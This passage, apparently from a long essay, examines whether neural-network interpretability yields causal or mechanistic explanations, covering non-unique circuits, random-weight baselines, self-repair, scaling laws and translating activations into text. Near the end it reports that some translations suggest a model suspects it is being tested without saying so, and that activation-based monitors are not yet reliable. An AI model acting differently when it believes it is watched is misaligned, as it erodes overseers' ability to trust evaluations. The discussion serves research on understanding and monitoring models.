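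The second way starts with an algorithm. There are 56 ways to build XOR from simpler gates within the depth of this network, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues chose two of them, searched for groups of units that could represent the intermediate steps, and tested each match with patches. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

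They repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five units. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2 per cent did by the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

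The small network in the previous section, which also computes XOR, shows how several explanations can pass the same tests. Its unit h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and h₂ computes AND. "OR minus AND" failed because one patch produced −1 where that explanation predicted 0. But if we check only whether the output is above one half, as we might for a yes-or-no answer, −1 and 0 both count as "no". "OR but not AND" then passes every patch, and so does "count minus twice AND".

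These two explanations don't conflict, because anyone who knows the count also knows whether at least one input is on. Many of the 45,543 explanations may be compatible too. For example, 85 circuits can each compute XOR by themselves. They conflict only if one is claimed to be the circuit the network uses, and running a circuit by itself doesn't test that claim. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which units run the same algorithm, but a network could run the same algorithm in two places.

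The real difficulty is with readings that assign different gates to the same unit. A unit with activations of 0, 1 and 2, like h₁, is an OR gate if we put the cut-off between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if we put it between 1 and 2. Sometimes the rest of the network rules out all but one reading. Here h₂ is already AND, and AND alone can't produce XOR, so only the OR reading of h₁ works. In the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, several readings were often consistent with the rest of the network.

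They conclude that current criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. They also doubt that preferring the simplest one would help, since it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation for needing one extra unit. They admit that large language models might not have this problem, but think that anyone who believes they don't should show why.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by outputting D after "A B C D … A B C". The circuits differed depending on whether the sequences used common or rare words. But connections found only in the circuits for rare words also helped the models continue sequences of common words, and in all but the smallest model a shared core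 recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. This result fits the ontic view, because the different circuits look like partial samples of one mechanism. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits for the same behaviour that were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers have to test whether circuits are interchangeable in each case.

### Random networks and the dead salmon

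In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has similar problems. They gave the language model BERT random weights instead of trained ones and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on the activations could still tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

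A network with random weights hasn't learned anything about films. But its activations depend on the words in the sentence, so a classifier can learn to recognise the effect of a word like "awful". The classifier has therefore found real information in the activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network uses it.

As a remedy, they propose applying the same method to copies of the network with random weights. Suppose a classifier is 80 per cent accurate on the trained network. If 30 out of 100 random copies do equally well, the result is no evidence that training produced anything of interest. When they applied such a test to such classifiers, some findings disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller. They call the test "a very low bar", because a method can pass it and still allow many different explanations of the trained network.

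### Mappings that do the computing

Tests by intervention can also succeed on random networks. The test for causal abstraction depends on a mapping between the network's activations and the steps of a simpler algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this mapping can be as complicated as one likes, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof has five assumptions:

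- One could list all the possible inputs, as one can with strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there is some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces a distinct pattern of activations. The mapping can identify the input from this pattern and look up what the algorithm would do with it. After a patch, the mapping can set the activations to values that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The match is then no evidence of how the network computes, because the mapping is doing the computing.

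The small XOR network shows why the second assumption matters. When only one input is on, the hidden units have the values 1 and 0, regardless of which input it is. The intermediate steps of the algorithm "A without B, or B without A" depend on which input is on, so no mapping, however complicated, can match the algorithm to this layer.

Sutter and colleagues also obtained matches without the last assumption. Their task was to identify the recipient in sentences where, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, who must be Juana. With flexible mappings, they matched a simple algorithm for this task to language models with random weights 100 per cent of the time, even though those models can't do the task.

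John Searle raised an earlier version of this problem when he suggested that some pattern of molecules in an ordinary wall matches the structure of a word-processing program. As Geiger and colleagues recount, such triviality arguments convinced many philosophers that a system doesn't perform a computation just because one can map its states onto the computation's states. David Chalmers answered by dividing the system into suitable parts and requiring the causal relations among them to match too. The proof by Sutter and colleagues shows that this answer depends heavily on which parts count as suitable.

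The natural reply is to restrict the mappings. Many researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps because they hypothesize that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. This restriction makes the test more informative. As one model learned the task about Juana and Kristi, the success of the linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible mappings succeeded from the start. But networks seem to encode some information non-linearly, and linear mappings may miss it.

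Linear mappings can mislead as well. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model with one direction that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but doesn't affect the output, and another that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the value along the first direction is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and the value along the second is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. A researcher patches along the diagonal between the two directions, copying from a sentence about one woman into a sentence about one man. The patch adds 3 to both values, so the second goes from −1 to +2 and the model writes "are" instead of "is". The model now appears to make verbs plural after "woman".

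This rule is easy to refute, because without the patch the model writes "is" after either word. The same error is harder to detect when the false explanation also predicts the right answers in normal use. Using linear mappings, Sutter and colleagues found such spurious features in real language models for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

A better safeguard is to test the mapping on cases not used to choose it. In the 2025 experiments, a flexible mapping trained on some names did poorly on sentences with other names, which suggests it had partly memorised its examples. Geiger and colleagues also think generalisation and prediction are the best guide to which mappings to allow.

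### When later layers make up for a missing one

Researchers often test whether part of a network matters by removing it, but other parts may then behave differently. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter language model completes factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. Each layer adds something to the scores the model uses to choose its next word. They measured how much a layer added directly to the leading answer's score, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

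The fall was usually smaller than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, because later layers might also depend on the missing output. When they removed an attention layer, which moves information between words, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Other layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the loss. If a layer had added 2 points to the score, removing it would lower the score by only about 0.6.

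So a small fall doesn't show that a part was unimportant. In Salmon's example of the bullet and the baseball, the window would likewise have broken without the bullet. Tracing processes works well here, and a complete trace of the network shows what the layer added in the original run. Woodward's account can also handle such cases, because it allows interventions on several variables at once. If we remove the layer and hold every later layer at its original activations, the score falls by the full 2 points. The two experiments answer different what-if questions, and a researcher needs to know which one an explanation is about.

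Rushing and Nanda (2024) later found a less orderly picture in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, while several models processed ordinary text. Later parts of the model often compensated, but the amount varied too much to be described by a fixed percentage such as 70 per cent. Sometimes the correct word's score even rose after the removal. Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from a step that rescales the model's total activations to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so this step enlarges whatever remains. If it enlarges a score of 15 by 2 per cent, the score rises by 0.3 without any other part replacing the head's function.

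Layers also counteract each other when researchers have not removed anything. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. The models learn this during training, and each layer adjusts its correction when researchers change the strength of the layer before it. Some apparent self-repair may therefore occur because the next layer no longer has anything to correct. A feature that researchers find in one layer may also be partly gone by the next.

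Some AI safety researchers conclude from self-repair that the computation in a network is multiply realisable, which is the philosophical term for a mental state or function that quite different arrangements can produce. If a network can produce a behaviour by several internal routes, they say, researchers can't attribute the behaviour to particular layers, and interventions on those layers are a weak basis for claims about safety. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable.

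The practical worry is reasonable, because disabling one route to a dangerous behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour is gone. But the evidence from self-repair doesn't support a general limit on causal explanation. The compensation is usually incomplete, and researchers discovered it by intervening on the network and identifying which later layers changed. Gases and Mendel's laws are also multiply realised, and causal explanations of them work well at a coarser level. The argument counts against explanations that attribute a behaviour to one set of parts on the basis of a single removal.

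Researchers can also respond by intervening many more times. The AI company Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a language model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. For questions of this type in three smaller models, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets. Each test copied in activations from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as "Simba". Copying activations into all 12 neurons changed which answer the model preferred in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the change alone.

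The neurons' effects are mostly additive, so the answer changes once enough of them act in the same direction. We therefore shouldn't infer that the model has two rival mechanisms in those 17 cases. If any four of twelve people can push a car up a slope, it makes no sense to ask which four are the real mechanism. A correct explanation describes how the contributions combine, and Yavuz could show this only by testing the subsets.

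Yavuz also found that whether neurons appear to matter can depend on what replaces their activations. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced one model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly varied between questions, so the model relied on them but did not use them to store which city was the answer.

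### Several explanations for different purposes

Another reply is to stop expecting a single explanation. In the first of their two papers, Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. In the paper on dead salmon, they go further and write that there is "no single 'correct' explanation of a neural network". They propose that researchers first specify which causal questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once these are fixed, the facts about the network determine which explanations do best, though several may tie.

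This preserves much of the ontic view, since people's purposes can't make it true that a model uses a plural verb after "woman". But defenders of the view can no longer assume that an explanation has found the one correct mechanism because it has passed the usual tests. They can still hold that there is one best account at each level of detail, but they need a reason beyond the fact that the network's weights are definite.

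Researchers can easily accept several explanations that differ only in detail, as "count" and "OR" do in the XOR network. Accepting two explanations is riskier when they agree on every tested input but predict different behaviour on others. Either is adequate for familiar inputs, but researchers need an experiment that distinguishes the two before relying on one for unfamiliar inputs.

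## Explaining neural networks without tracing their components

Some facts about a neural network have explanations that hold regardless of which circuit it uses. Researchers can use a network's design to explain why it fails at a task, or its training text to explain why its errors shrink at a certain rate, without identifying the units responsible. If these explanations are good, they count against the mechanism requirement, and at least one of them may also count against the causal requirement.

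### A network that can't tell who bit whom

In a language model, an attention layer starts with a list of numbers for each word and replaces it with a weighted average of information from all the words in the sentence. If *x*ᵢ stands for the numbers at word *i*, the layer's output there is

*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) *v*(*x*ⱼ) / Σⱼ *w*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

where *w* is how much weight word *i* puts on word *j*, and *v* is the information that word *j* supplies. Training determines *w* and *v*. But neither of them depends on where the words stand in the sentence, unless the designers add information about position.

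Suppose "dog", "bites" and "man" start as the numbers 1, 2 and 3, *w* is the sum of the two words' numbers, and *v* leaves a number unchanged. In "dog bites man", "dog" puts weights of 2, 3 and 4 on the three words, so its output is (2×1 + 3×2 + 4×3)/9, or about 2.22. The outputs for "bites" and "man" are about 2.17 and 2.13. In "man bites dog", "dog" still puts a weight of 2 on itself, 3 on "bites" and 4 on "man", so its output is again about 2.22. The outputs for "bites" and "man" are also unchanged, so the layer produces the same three numbers in the opposite order.

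Adding more attention layers doesn't help, and neither do the layers between them, which apply the same rule to each word separately. If the network then averages its outputs into a single result for the whole sentence, a step called pooling, that result is the same for both sentences. This is true for every possible *w* and *v*, so training can't change it. If we test the network on many such pairs, and the right answer is "yes" for exactly one sentence in each pair, it will get exactly half of the sentences right.

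A trace of one trained network would show that the two results match, but only for that network's weights. The match might then look like a coincidence. Lange made a similar point about working out the equilibria of two pendulums separately.

The argument resembles Euler's explanation of the Königsberg bridges. Designers can make success possible by adding numbers that record each word's position, or a mask that lets each word draw only on itself and earlier words. With a mask, "bites" draws on "dog" in one sentence and on "man" in the other, so the results will usually differ. By Woodward's 2003 test, the network's design is therefore a cause of its failure, just as the layout of the bridges is a cause of walkers' failure to cross each one exactly once. But the link between the design and the failure is a theorem, and on Lange's account the explanation works by showing that success was impossible,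 not by describing causes. The explanation also has the same problem with direction. If a network with pooling tells the two sentences apart, we can infer that it has a mask or information about position, but its success doesn't explain why the designers added either.

A defender of the causal requirement can reply that what appears on the screen also depends on the machine, as in the "Seattle" example, because computers round their results. In a common number format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. A real machine could therefore give slightly different results for the two sentences, although the theorem makes them equal. This makes the whole explanation mixed, as Jha and colleagues said about the strawberries. But the theorem, rather than the machine's workings, explains why every choice of weights fails.

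### How fast more text reduces error

Researchers measure a language model's error by its loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. The loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of training text and as a power of the model's size. AI companies rely on these regularities, called scaling laws, to plan a model's training.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, explain the exponent for the amount of text by two statistics of the text itself. One is how quickly correlations between words fade with distance. "Dog" makes "barked" more likely a few words later, but hardly affects the fiftieth word after it. They found that the strongest correlation between words *n* places apart falls roughly as *n*^−β. The other statistic is how much a longer context helps. Uncertainty about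 the next word, given the *n* words before it, falls towards a floor, and the part above the floor shrinks roughly as *n*^−γ. The derivation goes like this:

1. In a sample of *P* words, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√*P*. A model can't detect a real correlation that is weaker than this.
2. Correlations at distance *n* are strong enough if *n*^−β is greater than 1/√*P*. The model can therefore use context only up to a distance proportional to *P*^(1/(2β)).
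3. Suppose the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance. Its loss above the floor is then the uncertainty that remains with that much context.
4. Putting the distance into *n*^−γ gives: loss − floor ∝ *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, the formula implies that ten times as much text lets a model use about 3.7 times as much context, which removes about 35 per cent of the loss above the floor. The researchers then trained models on different amounts of text and measured the exponent directly.

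| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Measured, five smallest samples | Measured, all samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 (0.172 to 0.198) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.149 to 0.175 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 (0.116 to 0.166) | 0.132 to 0.155 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

This is a good match, especially since they didn't adjust anything to make the prediction fit. The measured exponent for TinyStories drifts downwards as they include larger samples. They expect the formula to fail once the useful context approaches a model's maximum context length.

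Most long strings of words occur only once, so nobody can estimate the uncertainty after them by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues instead used the losses of trained networks to estimate this uncertainty, from which γ is derived. This can make the explanation look circular, because it uses measurements of networks to explain networks. But several quite different designs gave nearly the same curve, which would be surprising if γ reflected the networks more than the text. The value for WikiText is less secure because it rests on the first three points of the curve. The useful contexts in the experiments were also only a few tens of words or pieces of words long, far shorter than the largest models can handle.

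The explanation is causal by Woodward's test. Rewriting the stories to raise β to 1 while keeping γ the same would lower the predicted exponent from 0.185 to about 0.16. Comparing TinyStories with Wikipedia isn't a clean intervention, since the two differ in many other ways, but researchers can vary β and γ separately in artificial languages.

The derivation uses a lot of mathematics, including the statistical result about chance correlations, but the exponent is not inevitable in the way the word-order failure is, because the third step is an assumption about how networks learn. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, whose loss would then fall more slowly. In some artificial languages, a type of network often used for images does better than the formula allows. The mathematics therefore describes how a cause affects training, as the integral does for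 Woodward's charged wire.

Cagnetta and colleagues describe a "learning mechanism" in which more text lets a model use longer contexts. This is a mechanism only in the loose sense that Salmon applied to natural selection, and it includes no parts of the network. They suggest that many deep network designs may share the same exponents, as physical systems in one universality class do.

The formula doesn't cover the size of the model. To isolate the effect of the text, the researchers used models large enough that making them larger didn't help. An older idea about model size, which Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan developed in 2020, starts from the number of dimensions, *d*, along which the data vary. If a network in effect divides the data into small regions and fits each one separately, halving the width of the regions takes 2^*d* times as many of them. The error would therefore fall slowly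 as the network grows if the data have many dimensions. This explanation is also causal by Woodward's test, because researchers can train networks on data with fewer dimensions.

Scaling laws have several rival explanations. Cagnetta and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which the loss followed a power law even though the data, such as random walks on a network of points, contained no obvious power laws. So power laws in text may not be necessary for scaling laws in general, though they could still determine the exponent for English.

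### Very wide networks and faulty training data

Another approach explains a network's behaviour by its width, the number of units in each layer. Suppose the output is calculated by adding or subtracting the activation of each of *n* units, then dividing by √*n* to keep it from growing with the width. With 100 units, training can raise the output by 1 by changing each activation by 0.1. With 10,000 units, a change of 0.01 in each is enough. As the width increases without limit, the change needed in each unit approaches zero, but the output can still change as much as the task requires.

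Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that a neural network's training becomes simple enough to calculate in the limit of infinite width. A function called a kernel gives how much a training step on one example changes the output for another, and in this limit the kernel stays fixed throughout training. The network's error is then a sum of independent patterns, each of which shrinks as *e*^(−λ*t*), where *t* is training time and λ depends on the kernel. If λ is ten times as large for one pattern as for another, the second still has 63 per cent of its error when the first is down to 1 per cent. These differences in λ explain why a very wide network learns some patterns sooner than others, without any description of what individual units do.

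Researchers can train the same design with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units in each layer, so width can be a cause by Woodward's test. They cannot build an infinitely wide network or an infinite magnet, but either idealisation is harmless if large finite cases behave almost identically.

For language models, assuming that features stay fixed often does harm. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that these models learn features of grammar and meaning during training, so theories that assume fixed features offer "limited guidance" on how the models improve with more data. Llama's 28 neurons for addition are also hard to account for if units barely move from their random starting values. The kernel theory explains networks near the limit well, but most people want explanations of other networks.

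Particular training examples can also explain a behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training data included prompts translated into English and paired with responses still in the original language. Like "because of the drug", this etiological explanation cites a cause but no mechanism. It implies that the model would have switched languages less often without those examples, which one could test by retraining it without them.

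### Grimsley's case against existing accounts

In *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, Grimsley argues that causal accounts of explanation fail for deep networks and that existing non-causal accounts also fall short. To explain an output causally, Grimsley says, we have to intervene on one part of the network at a time and find out what depends on it. But a deep network has so many connected units that we can't separate the value of one from the values of the others, so such interventions are impossible.

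Grimsley's main example is a network that judges whether film reviews are favourable. Its attention weights seemed to show that words such as "waste" mattered. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace altered the weights so that a word like "was" appeared important instead, and the network still gave the same score. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith deleted many of the highest weights, and the output again stayed the same. Both pairs concluded that attention weights don't explain the output. Grimsley accepts this conclusion but objects that neither pair controlled the rest of the network, and thinks nobody could.

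Current practice shows this is too pessimistic. When researchers patch an activation, they cut it off from whatever normally determines it, however closely it was connected to other units. Grimsley allows that researchers can intervene on attention weights, and they can overwrite any other activation in much the same way. Yavuz tested every subset of 12 neurons. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and found that these neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation" in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

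Grimsley's claim that nobody could grasp a complete account of the causal relations among all the units is more plausible. But Woodward doesn't require a complete account, and the sum 14 explains fairly well why Llama answers "February". Grimsley also defines a non-interpretable system as one in which no pattern of dependence can be established. This definition implies that a non-interpretable system has no causal explanation, but it doesn't show that any particular network is non-interpretable.

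Grimsley is more hopeful about non-causal accounts, but finds a problem with each. Mathematics alone can't explain how a network distinguishes strawberries from bananas, because the answer also depends on how the fruits themselves differ. That seems right, but a network's inability to use word order is a fact about the network alone, and mathematics can explain it. Grimsley also considers explaining a network by a model, but objects that the trained network is itself the model that needs explaining. A separate, simpler model avoids this problem, and researchers use one when they test for causal abstraction.

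Grimsley also objects to how Brent Harrison and colleagues explained the moves of a network that played the video game *Frogger*. They trained a second network to produce the explanations, using what human players had said in similar situations. These explanations sounded sensible, but nothing ensured that they were true of the first network. Grimsley adds that appealing to a second black box explains nothing and leaves us with two things to explain.

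### Translating activations into words

This objection has become more important because Anthropic now uses language models to describe what happens inside other language models. In the December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so what they write may reveal less.

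Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems directly. Cammarata is more optimistic about reverse-engineering and thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The difficulty of reverse-engineering networks makes a complete mechanistic account a poor standard for judging the explanations people can give, though it doesn't show that networks lack mechanisms.

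Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translation method uses two further copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards texts that lead to accurate reconstructions, and the reconstructions eventually capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. As Anthropic acknowledges, nobody can directly check whether a translation is accurate. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains information about the activation, but not that the text is true. If a passage is about a royal dynasty, for example, the translation may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

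Williams and colleagues note that philosophers sometimes contrast mechanistic models with merely descriptive ones, which don't aim to capture a system's causal structure. A translation by itself is descriptive, and even an accurate one may describe something that doesn't affect the answer, like the circle of months that Llama represents but doesn't use to add. To explain the answer, researchers also have to show that changing what the translation describes would change the answer.

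Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The translation at the end of that line suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". In the translation, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

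The translation, together with this experiment, helps explain the rhyme. It identifies something inside the model that makes a difference to the last word, so it satisfies Woodward's test, though imperfectly. But it doesn't describe a mechanism, because it doesn't show how a plan to use "rabbit" leads the model to write the rest of the line.

The experiment also answers much of Grimsley's objection about the second black box. A doctor can rely on a scanner without knowing how it works if there is independent evidence that it is reliable. The explanations of *Frogger* had no such support, whereas researchers can edit a translation and see what happens. But they need the other copy of the model to turn the edited text into an activation, so when an edit fails, they can't immediately tell whether the translation was wrong or the reconstruction was poor.

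Other translations have weaker support as explanations. Some suggest that a model suspects it is being tested, even when its output doesn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such translations more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the translations describe something real, but it would take a further intervention to show that the suspicion affects the model's behavior.

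### Why this network gave this answer

Explanations that leave out a network's internal workings usually can't explain why it gave a particular answer. The word-order theorem explains why a network gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same score, but not why that score is 0.8 instead of 0.3. Kernel theory is an exception, because it expresses each answer of an infinitely wide network as a weighted sum over the training examples. But this works only because such a network doesn't learn new features, whereas language models do.

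The faulty training examples explain why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages, but not why it did so for some English prompts and not others. In one case it answered in Russian after a prompt that mentioned vodka. It still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the mention of vodka wasn't necessary. The translations suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This is the kind of explanation we want, but it is a claim about what was happening inside the model.

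Scaling laws concern the average loss over a large amount of text. They predict that a model similar to Llama but trained on ten times as much text would have a lower loss overall. They don't predict whether that model would correctly answer "twenty months after October", which Llama gets wrong, or explain Llama's mistake. Feucht and colleagues patched activations inside Llama and found that it likely makes this mistake because it adds correctly but fails to turn the sum, 30, into a month.
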